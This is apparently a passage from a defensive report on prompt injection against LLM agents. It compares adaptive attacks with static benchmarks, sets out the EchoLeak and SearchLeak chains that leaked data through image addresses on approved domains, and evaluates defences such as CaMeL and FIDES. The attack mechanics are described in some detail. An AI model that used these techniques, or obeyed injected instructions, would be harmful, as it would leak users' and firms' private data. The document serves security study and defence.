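The fourth method was a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

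These conditions favour the attacker. Against detectors, the search could also use the detector's label and confidence score, which the sender of an email would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. A sender could still recreate some of these conditions by testing attacks on a private copy of a public detector.

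### Static and adaptive results

The researchers tested the search attack on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the attack succeeded. "Static" refers to AgentDojo's fixed "important message" injection, and "adaptive" refers to the search attack.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Meta-SecAlign 70B, static | Meta-SecAlign 70B, adaptive |
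|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 5 | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 1 | 99 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 4 | 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 6 | 94 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 0 | 64 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26 | 94 | 75 | 4 | 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 4 | 82 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 0 | 84 |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a static test would have shown no difference between the eight rows.

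Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of static attacks only from 30% to 28%, so it did little even before the attacker adapted. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a static rate of about 2% for the model by itself, compared with 96% under the adaptive search.

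MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls from the two runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of how MELON works and in 95% with a full description. It found texts that triggered the harmful action in the ordinary run but not in the second one.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to attack StruQ and DataSentinel outside AgentDojo. No handwritten attack had succeeded against StruQ more than 2% of the time, but theirs succeeded in every case they tried. They also bypassed DataSentinel every time, switching the model from its assigned classification task to one the attacker chose. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model without the defence.

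The results are more mixed for GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded in about 38 of the 80 cases with Spotlighting and 60 without a defence. Nasr and colleagues still conclude that defences based on prompting are no more robust than the undefended model. They ran one search per case and report that results vary considerably between runs, which could explain some of the difference. They believe the search would also defeat GPT-5 Mini with a larger budget, but they did not test this.

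PIGuard resisted the search better than the other detectors, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 74% without a defence. Protect AI's detector also reduced the figure to 39%, yet 90% of attacks still succeeded. Prompt Guard 2 had little effect on either the agent's usefulness or the attacks.

Many successful injections present the attacker's action as a routine step that the user's task requires. A detector can't easily flag them without also flagging ordinary business messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as a limited part of a defence, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

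### What the contestants achieved

The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios. Each scenario had at least one contestant who succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most individual submissions failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. In other comparisons, the success rate was higher with the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard 2 and 23.8% with it. Prompt Guard 2 probably didn't help the attackers. The rates per submission are a poor way to rank defences because contestants varied greatly in skill and effort, and the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was active.

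### Retests in 2026

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier study with similar findings, in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed each of eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search attack on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, again with 80 cases and up to 800 attempts each. After Meta-SecAlign's training, static attacks on this model had succeeded 2.2% of the time. Under the search attack, the success rate was 81.3% without the training and 78.8% with it, so almost all of the benefit disappeared.

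They then trained a version on which the search succeeded in only 7 of the 80 cases (8.8%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. This version completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original model.

Two changes to the training explain the improvement. Meta-SecAlign learns from fixed injections, while for SecPO a program makes up to 240 attempts to find an injection that works on the model's current version, and the model then trains on the best one. To save computing time, the researchers found the injections with a smaller Llama model and reused them for Qwen. Nasr and colleagues had argued that adversarial training helps only if the search for attacks happens during training.

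The other change is to the loss. Meta-SecAlign's loss compares the model in training with the original model's response to the injected text. Because the original model often obeys injections, this comparison limits how well the model in training learns to resist them. SecPO instead compares the model in training with the original model's response to the same text without the injection.

Suppose the original model gives the genuine answer a probability of 0.1 and the attacker's answer 0.6 when the injection is present, and 0.6 and 0.01 when it is not. With β set to 1, Meta-SecAlign's loss starts at 0.69, as it does for every example. SecPO's loss starts at 5.9:

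−log σ(log(0.1 / 0.6) − log(0.6 / 0.01)) ≈ 5.9

If the injection had no effect on the original model, SecPO's loss would also start at 0.69. The training therefore concentrates on injections that change the model's behaviour.

The result partly answers *The Attacker Moves Second*, because it suggests that a model can learn to resist attacks of this strength. The model also resisted a reinforcement-learning attack that its training had not included. On the stray-question test by Zverev and colleagues, that attack succeeded in 1.8% of cases within ten attempts, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. But Chen, Peng and colleagues were testing their own defence. Their co-author Chawin Sitawarin built the original search attack, so their reproduction of it is more likely to be faithful, but it is not independent.

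He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. They tested seven defences on a Qwen model with four billion parameters and recorded the most successful attack of each type against each defence. The average success rate of these attacks was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. This gap may be too large, since they measured the static rate on 420 cases and the adaptive rate on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

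Their own defence trains the model to reason about whether its next tool call serves the user's task. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, or in at most 3 of the 40 cases. Nobody outside the two teams seems to have attacked either new defence yet, and Meta-SecAlign also looked strong before others attacked it.

Adaptive attacks are also becoming easier to produce. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers gave the code of three defences, including DataSentinel and MELON, to AI coding assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants worked out the defences' hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50 to 60%.

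### Repeated attempts

A low success rate for one attempt offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and more than 99.9% over 800. The same calculation applies to an attacker who sends one email to each of 100 firms and needs only one email to work.

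Real attempts are not independent. Some systems resist every version of an attack, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested, which lowers the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. An adaptive attacker raises that chance by learning from failures.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how long such learning can take. Their program made ten attacks per round, trying to extract three secrets from the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks were direct injections, and the researchers had switched off the model's built-in safety filters.

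After 25 rounds (250 attacks), no defence had leaked all the secrets. When the researchers continued, all five defences that relied on a model failed, the first after 39 rounds (390 attacks) and the last after 277 (2,770 attacks). The attacks usually succeeded suddenly, after a long period of scores near zero. A test that stopped at 250 attacks would have missed all five failures.

Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on an output filter written in ordinary code, which blocked any response that contained passages from the system prompt (although the six runs of 5,000 that they describe would make 30,000). However, their scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact text, so if the model had encoded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would not have counted it. The study therefore shows that a fixed rule can reliably block a specified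 string, but not that it keeps the information secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which the paper recommends for verifying such defences.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty and colleagues (2026) describe their result as consistent with deterministic checks outside the model being harder to defeat than detection, but not as proof of it.

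### LLMail-Inject: attacking several defences at once

The mail assistant would probably use more than one defence. Microsoft and several partners tested such combinations in a public contest, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMail-Inject*. The 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated mail assistant and tried to make it send a message to an address the organisers had chosen. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a figure from another email.

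Participants knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded, but they couldn't see the model's response. They made 461,640 submissions in total. In the first phase, about 3,000 of some 371,000 submissions (0.8%) got past the defence and made the assistant send the message the attacker wanted.

The defences included Spotlighting, Microsoft's text classifier, a judge model and TaskTracker. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads outside text to detect whether the text has changed the task. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini at the hardest level. A team counts as successful if at least one of its submissions succeeded.

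| Defence | Teams that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9 |
| TaskTracker | 44.0 |
| Judge model | 31.8 |
| All combined | 16.6 |

Combining the defences roughly halved the share of teams that succeeded compared with the judge alone, but one team in six still succeeded. Across all levels, teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 506 submissions before their first success against the judge, compared with 89 against the text classifier, though the number varied very widely between teams.

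Evading a filter often weakened the attack. The assistant called the email tool in about 19% of the cases that a defence detected, but in only 4% of those that no defence detected.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. No submission then defeated the full combination of defences on GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging, though the second phase had only a quarter as many submissions as the first. Abdelnabi and colleagues also changed several defences at once, so they can't say which change helped most.

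Newer models remained vulnerable to attacks from the contest. When the attacks were replayed unchanged against models without external filters, they succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta-SecAlign and 22.8% on GPT-5. AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded 0.2% of the time on GPT-5. Because the replayed attacks were also fixed texts, some of the difference between static and adaptive results may come from the narrow wording of older benchmarks.

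### When two filters are better than one

If one filter misses 10% of attacks and a second also misses 10%, together they miss 1% only if their errors are independent:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

The pair of filters still misses 10% of attacks if both fail on exactly the same ones, and misses none if they never fail on the same attack.

The LLMail-Inject data lets us check this on real attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues re-ran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase submissions that had made the assistant call the email tool. The last column below is the product of the individual miss rates. All figures are percentages.

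| Pair of detectors | Missed by the first | Missed by the second | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 and on Phi-4 | 23.9 | 11.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 39.6 | 11.9 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 39.6 | 23.9 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

The two TaskTracker versions missed the same attacks over two and a half times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The errors of the classifier and the Phi-3 version, which work differently, were much closer to independent. This fits the argument in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that detectors with different mechanisms are harder to evade together. A firm that buys a second filter would therefore gain less from a near copy of the first than from one that works differently.

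An adaptive attacker makes the filters' errors less independent by looking for texts that pass both. Nasr and colleagues report that they could still bypass combinations of guardrails. But in Deep and colleagues' experiment, a combination without the output filter lasted 500 rounds without revealing a secret, although each part had failed alone. It leaked only minor details, in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The researchers ran this test only once.

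Combining filters also increases false alarms: two independent filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages will together wrongly flag 1.99%. For the mail assistant, that would be about 1,990 messages a day instead of 1,000.

### Vassilev's impossibility proof

According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, a mathematical proof shows that some prompt will always defeat any finite set of guardrails. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the proof in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*. The argument in his manuscript, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), is narrower than the article's description.

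Vassilev first considers an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy classes some prompts as unacceptable and blocks them. A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. He then argues as follows:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding harmless words to one of them produces a longer one.
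2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement.
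4. That program would be short, because it needs only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed code has 10,000 bits and n is one million, the program has about 10,020 bits. It would output a prompt that supposedly no program under a million bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any of these prompts.

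Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. From this, Vassilev concludes in a single sentence that every policy will let some adversarial prompts through.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof as written. The unprovable statement is about the length of a program, which a guardrail doesn't need to know to block a prompt. By definition, the policy even blocks the prompts used in the proof. A guardrail that rejected every prompt would satisfy the theorem, and no attack would get past it. Vassilev also argues informally that a finite set of rules can't cover the unlimited ways of disguising a harmful request. This is plausible for a system that has to stay useful, but it isn't part of the proof.

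He extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. That limit would make a complete list of forbidden prompts possible in principle, though far too long to compile. In one of the two cases in the proof for this version, the statement about program length is false, so the checker is right to reject it and has not missed a truth.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that if whether a program is dangerous depends on its behaviour, no algorithm can block every dangerous program an agent wants to run without also blocking some harmless ones. A filter that also blocks some harmless programs could still block every dangerous one.

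Neither result shows how much effort a bypass would take. Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt and that adding rules can make their work harder. Even if a successful prompt exists, an attacker might find it in 14 attempts or never. Similarly, someone could guess any password, but a long random one is secure because guessing it would take too long. For current guardrails, only experiments can give an idea of the effort needed. Vassilev's practical aim, according to Help Net Security, is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have.

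### What real attackers attempt

Contests and automated searches show what a determined attacker can do, but not how common such attackers are in practice. Help Net Security reports that prompt injection became a recurring problem in live systems during 2025. Chen, Peng and colleagues cite an incident in which an attacker hijacked a coding agent through the title of a GitHub issue. Neither source reports how many attempts attackers made or whether they adapted to a defence.

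Some known attacks were simple. For example, the companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons asked the assistant to remember them as trusted sources. An attacker who sends one text to thousands of recipients has little reason to study a particular firm's shield, so static tests that include similar texts are reasonably informative about such attacks.

A targeted attacker also faces obstacles that the researchers removed. The sender of the supplier's email wouldn't see the assistant's reasoning or a score from 1 to 10, and hundreds of failed emails might alert the firm. Contestants in LLMail-Inject had detailed feedback and no penalty for failure, yet over 99% of their submissions failed. But an attacker can rehearse elsewhere, and may not need feedback. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest, without revising any that failed. Of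 these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

The value of a shield therefore depends on who is attacking. Suppose the shield misses 5% of fixed texts and 95% of an adaptive attacker's texts, and that nine of the mail assistant's 10 daily injections are fixed texts and one comes from an adaptive attacker. On average, 1.4 injections a day would get through (9 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95). The shield would stop 86% of injections, but about two-thirds of those that reached the model would come from the adaptive attacker.

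## What limits the damage once an injection gets through?

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their firm's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email from outside a firm could make Copilot leak private data. The attack worked as soon as an employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the employee hadn't opened the email or clicked on anything.

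The researchers reported the weakness to Microsoft, which finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft confirmed that the weakness had affected no customers, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

### How the data got out

The EchoLeak attack had to get past four protections in turn, so an effective control at any one of them would have kept the data inside the firm. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) suggest controls for each step, but they worked from public accounts and ran no experiments.

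1. The email passed Microsoft's injection classifier. The researchers had addressed the instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI, so the email resembled ordinary business mail. Copilot could have left outside mail out of its searches unless the employee asked for it, which works whether or not a classifier recognises the attack.

2. Copilot combined the email with private data. It put the stranger's email and the firm's internal documents into the same input, and the email told the model to pick out the most sensitive information. If Copilot had processed outside mail separately, the model would have had no internal documents to take information from.

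3. The link filter failed. The email made the model write the data into the address of an image on the researchers' server. Copilot's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing them. It could have displayed only a few permitted kinds of formatting, with no outside images.

4. An allowed domain carried the data out. Copilot's web page let the browser load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and offered a service that fetched any web address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the researchers' server. Microsoft could have removed the service from the list or restricted which addresses it would fetch.

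Only Microsoft could make these changes. Ravia knows of no setting with which a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack.

### A rule that worked as written

The link filter and the list of approved domains are both deterministic code, with no model to mislead. The filter failed because it recognised fewer ways of writing a link than the browser did. Similarly, shields can miss an injection written with altered characters that the model can still read.

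The browser loaded the image only from an approved domain, as the list required. But the firm needed to keep its data from reaching a stranger's server, and the list ensures that only if no approved domain forwards requests elsewhere. Deterministic controls therefore need testing too, especially their exceptions.

The security company Varonis found a similar chain in Copilot's enterprise search a year later (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The employee had to click a link to Microsoft's own website, and Copilot followed instructions in the link's address as if the employee had typed them. It searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's software made such images harmless only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to an approved domain, this time Bing's, which forwarded it to the attacker's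 server. Microsoft rated the weakness (CVE-2026-42824) critical and fixed it.

In both cases, the data left through a Microsoft service that fetched URLs on request. Varonis recommends checking every approved domain for such services and cleaning the model's output before the browser displays any of it.

Separating outside mail from internal documents would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the instructions arrived as the user's own request. A block on outbound requests would have worked against both attacks.

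### Taking away one of three powers

Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out in one system. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) presents a similar rule, based on an idea by Tim Kellogg, that an agent should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or send data out.

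The mail assistant has all three, but it rarely needs them for the same task. It has to read strangers' text to summarise the morning's messages, but it doesn't need to send anything. When an employee asks it to send a customer the price list, it needs the firm's files but not the unread mail. The application could therefore give the assistant different tools for each task.

Removing the sending tool isn't enough. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser loaded an image, without Copilot sending an email. The firm would also have to block outside images and links, web searches that contain private data, and calendar invitations to outsiders.

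An agent with only two of the three powers can still do harm. If the assistant can read strangers' mail and send messages but can't open the firm's files, an injection could still make it send a colleague a false instruction. Red Hat also warns that attackers may find ways to manipulate input that a firm considers trusted.

Narrow permissions limit how much an attacker can reach. Copilot searched with all the employee's access rights, so SearchLeak exposed whatever the employee could read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving an agent no more access than its user has, and less where possible. If an employee can open 50,000 files but a question about an invoice requires only the 200 in one folder, the assistant should search only that folder. An injection then can't reach a price list stored elsewhere.

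Tools can also be too powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a common file-search command that can also run programs on the files it finds. They suggest replacing it with a tool that only searches. Microsoft recommends granting privileges only when the agent needs them and removing them after each use.

### Asking the employee first

The application can also hold each outgoing message until the employee approves it. Employees usually expect to check a message they asked the assistant to write. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a fairly small burden on a computer screen, but a much larger one when the employee talks to the assistant through a phone or watch.

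Skipping approval for mail within the firm can be unsafe even if the data stays inside. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could trigger a message asking an employee to ignore a security alert.

If the firm's assistants prepare 2,000 messages a day and staff spend 15 seconds checking each one, approvals will take more than eight hours of staff time a day. If only messages to new outside addresses need approval, and there are 100 of these a day, the checks will take 25 minutes.

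People may also review approval requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, although they don't measure how often this happens. Even a careful employee can miss an attack, since an injection can hide stolen data in a draft using invisible characters.

Approval also protects only the actions it covers. An approval step for outgoing mail would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot didn't send any mail.

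### Six designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so their six designs restrict what the agent can do. The table shows these designs applied to the mail assistant.

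| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | An injected email can't affect the model's choice |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any mail | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each email and returns, say, yes or no | Produce a wrong answer about that email |
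| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another, without tools, reads the mail | Distort what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Distort the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the choice of action, if the injection is in the request |

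The first five designs protect mainly against injections in outside material, while context minimisation protects against injections in the request itself. In SearchLeak, the request told Copilot to put the search result into an image address. Context minimisation might have removed that instruction before Copilot wrote its answer.

Planning in advance suits most office tasks. An assistant asked to tell an employee's regular collaborators about a holiday can plan to find the collaborators and then write to each of them, without naming anyone in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore expect a mail and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness, provided it can write flexible plans.

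### CaMeL on the mail assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) as their example of the code-then-execute design. CaMeL also adds labels and a policy check.

Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to reply to the latest invoice question from a supplier called Hale with the payment date. A planning model receives only this request and the descriptions of the tools. Before anyone opens the email, the model writes a program, which might look like this in simplified form:

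```
supplier = contacts.find("Hale")
email    = mail.latest(from=supplier, about="invoice")
number   = reader("Which invoice does this ask about?", email)
date     = accounts.payment_date(number)
mail.send(to=supplier, body="Payment date: " + date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. On the third line, it passes the email to a quarantined reader, a language model that has no tools and can only return an answer. The planning model never sees the email.

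The interpreter also labels each value with its sources and with who may read it:

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `supplier` | The firm's address book | Staff |
| `number` | Hale's email | Staff and Hale |
| `date` | Hale's email and the firm's accounts | Staff and the company on the invoice |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the firm's policy. For `mail.send`, the policy might require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message.

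If the email contains the white-text request for the price list, the reader may follow it and return text about prices instead of an invoice number. The accounts system then finds no matching invoice, and the program stops. The price list can't leave the firm this way because the program has no step that opens or sends it.

A more careful attacker might make the reader return another company's invoice number. The accounts system would then return that company's payment date, but the policy check would block the message because Hale isn't allowed to see that date. A fixed plan without labels would have sent the message.

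If the reader returns the number of a different Hale invoice, everything passes the check and Hale receives the wrong date.

The labels also help when the employee asks the assistant to send an invoice to the address in a supplier's email. A judge model that can't read the email has no way to check the address. CaMeL's label shows that the address came from untrusted text, so the policy can refuse the call or ask the employee to confirm it. The employee would then have to approve only the unusual messages.

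### Later tests of CaMeL

CaMeL's planning model has to write code without access to the data that the code will process. For example, the code for reading an email depends on whether the email tool returns a single block of text or separate fields for sender, date and body. An ordinary agent can look at the result first. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, found that CaMeL performed reasonably only after the researchers added the output format to every tool description. They consider this a modest job that a firm needs to do only once for each set of tools.

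*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with several models on three of AgentDojo's environments. Attack success rates stayed in single digits, but the share of ordinary tasks completed depended heavily on the planning model, ranging from under 40% with one to about 60% or more with another. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of the tasks, and up to 50.4% of attacks succeeded.

According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter text, because the model has to write a whole program instead of choosing the next tool.

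### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that also uses labels. Unlike CaMeL, which writes its program in advance, FIDES lets the agent choose one step at a time.

Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

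{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}

Before a tool call, FIDES can check that untrusted text did not influence the decision to take an action with real consequences, and that everyone who would receive data is allowed to read it.

Under these rules, an ordinary agent that read one stranger's email could no longer send anything, because its whole conversation would become untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, a named container that the agent can pass to a tool without seeing what is inside. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the agent has a separate model summarise the variable, then sends the result without reading it.

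The agent may need information from a variable to decide what to do next. Suppose an employee asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The separate model can answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the emails contain a request. The agent may read this answer, because a single "yes" or "no" can hardly contain an injection. If the answer is "yes", the separate model extracts the details, and the agent passes them to the calendar without seeing them.

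The firm has to decide how much influence untrusted text may have on an action. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries three (2³ = 8). A free-text answer has no such limit, so FIDES can treat it differently.

### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks. None succeeded against FIDES with policy checks on, but 21 did with them off, because the agent could open its variables and act on what it read.

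The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column gives the percentage of tasks in which the next step depends on data that the agent has to read.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks | Next step depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
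| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | – |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent under the same checks. But average task completion fell from about 84% with the unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES, which is a large loss for a firm that currently has no such checks.

The loss was 16 points in the office environment, which is the closest to the mail assistant. Under attack, FIDES completed 64.0% of the office tasks and the unprotected agent completed 62.8%. However, very few of the mail assistant's messages carry injections, so the results without an attack matter more for its everyday usefulness.

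Some of the failures were mistakes by GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names or called an unnecessary tool that brought untrusted data into the conversation. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, FIDES increased its lead over the checked ordinary agent from 8 to 16 points, and its score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Newer models may further reduce the loss in task completion, although AutoDojo's results for CaMeL show that it can still be large.

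Three attacks on FIDES with the checks on were successful by AgentDojo's scoring, but Costa and colleagues discounted all three after inspecting them. Across their tests, they discounted attacks that the policy had blocked, actions that it allowed, and attacks that only altered text. These choices make sense for testing whether FIDES enforces its policy, but a firm might still consider a permitted action or a false summary harmful.

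All the attacks used one fixed type of injection. This limitation matters less for FIDES than for a detector, because no wording can get a forbidden action past the policy check. An adaptive attacker could still look for harmful actions that the policy permits, and this test did not measure how many there are.

### When the email has to decide the next step

An employee may want the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email asks. A planner can't write the steps for that task in advance because they are in the email.

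In AgentDojo's banking environment, many tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as Costa and colleagues intended, because the file was untrusted and the agent could not make a payment after reading it.

A firm can allow some of these tasks by giving the reading model a short list of actions to choose from, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or sending an out-of-office reply. An injection then can't trigger an action outside the list, but it can still make the model choose the wrong action from it.

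Red Hat describes a related design in which agents without privileges convert untrusted text into a few approved data types, and an agent with privileges sees only those. Developers have to build this for each application, and the conversion can remove context that the agent needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a similar design for programming assistants, which could receive outside code only as a formal description with function names limited to 30 characters. The assistant would then lose the explanations and examples that programmers often rely on.

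### Labels and policies can be wrong

Both CaMeL and FIDES depend on labels that somebody has to assign. Costa and colleagues treated a field in AgentDojo as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so their labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A firm doesn't have a list of possible attack locations for its own systems. If it trusts its customer database but customers can write their own company names, an injection in a name would count as trusted text.

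Costa and colleagues mention that a system could run a prompt injection detector on a document and label it trusted if the detector finds nothing, but they warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantees. If the mail assistant did this with a shield that misses 5% of attacks, one injection would be labeled trusted every two days on average (10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a day). The policy check would then treat it like text from a reliable source.

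Labels can also be too strict. FIDES can use the addresses on an email to infer who may read it, but the firm may have shared its contents more widely. The policy would then block legitimate messages until someone corrected the label.

Writing the policies also takes work. CaMeL has a separate, manually written set for each AgentDojo environment. Progent, another defence, has a language model write the policy from the user's request. *CapLite* (2026) describes Progent as checking each tool call and updating the policy after every successful one. Using a model saves manual work, but the model may write a policy that allows too much. If the updates use tool output, an injection might also influence the policy.

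A correct policy doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. In one banking task, an employee asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent saw a large amount, assumed the transaction was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. It had used only trusted data, so the policy allowed the change.

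### Harm within permitted actions

A file assistant that plans ahead might need two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if an injection can control what the commands work on, it could make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public drive, even though the assistant would use only the commands in its plan.

FIDES also can't prevent every leak through an agent's behaviour. Suppose the assistant is supposed to send Hale a standard reminder only if an internal file shows that a contract is about to end. Even if the reminder contains nothing from the file, Hale can infer from receiving it that the contract is about to end. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks, because doing so would prevent the agent from sending almost anything to outsiders once it had read confidential data.

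An injection can also do harm without an extra tool call. If an employee asks for a summary of three emails, one of them may contain an instruction for the reading model to return an empty summary. The plan stays the same and the policy check passes, but the employee doesn't learn what was in the other two emails.

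## What should a red-team report on prompt injection contain?

Every control in the mail assistant, from the prompt shield to the check before a tool call, can fail. A red-team report should show which of them failed, how often and under what conditions, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and check a fix.

### How an automated red-team tool works

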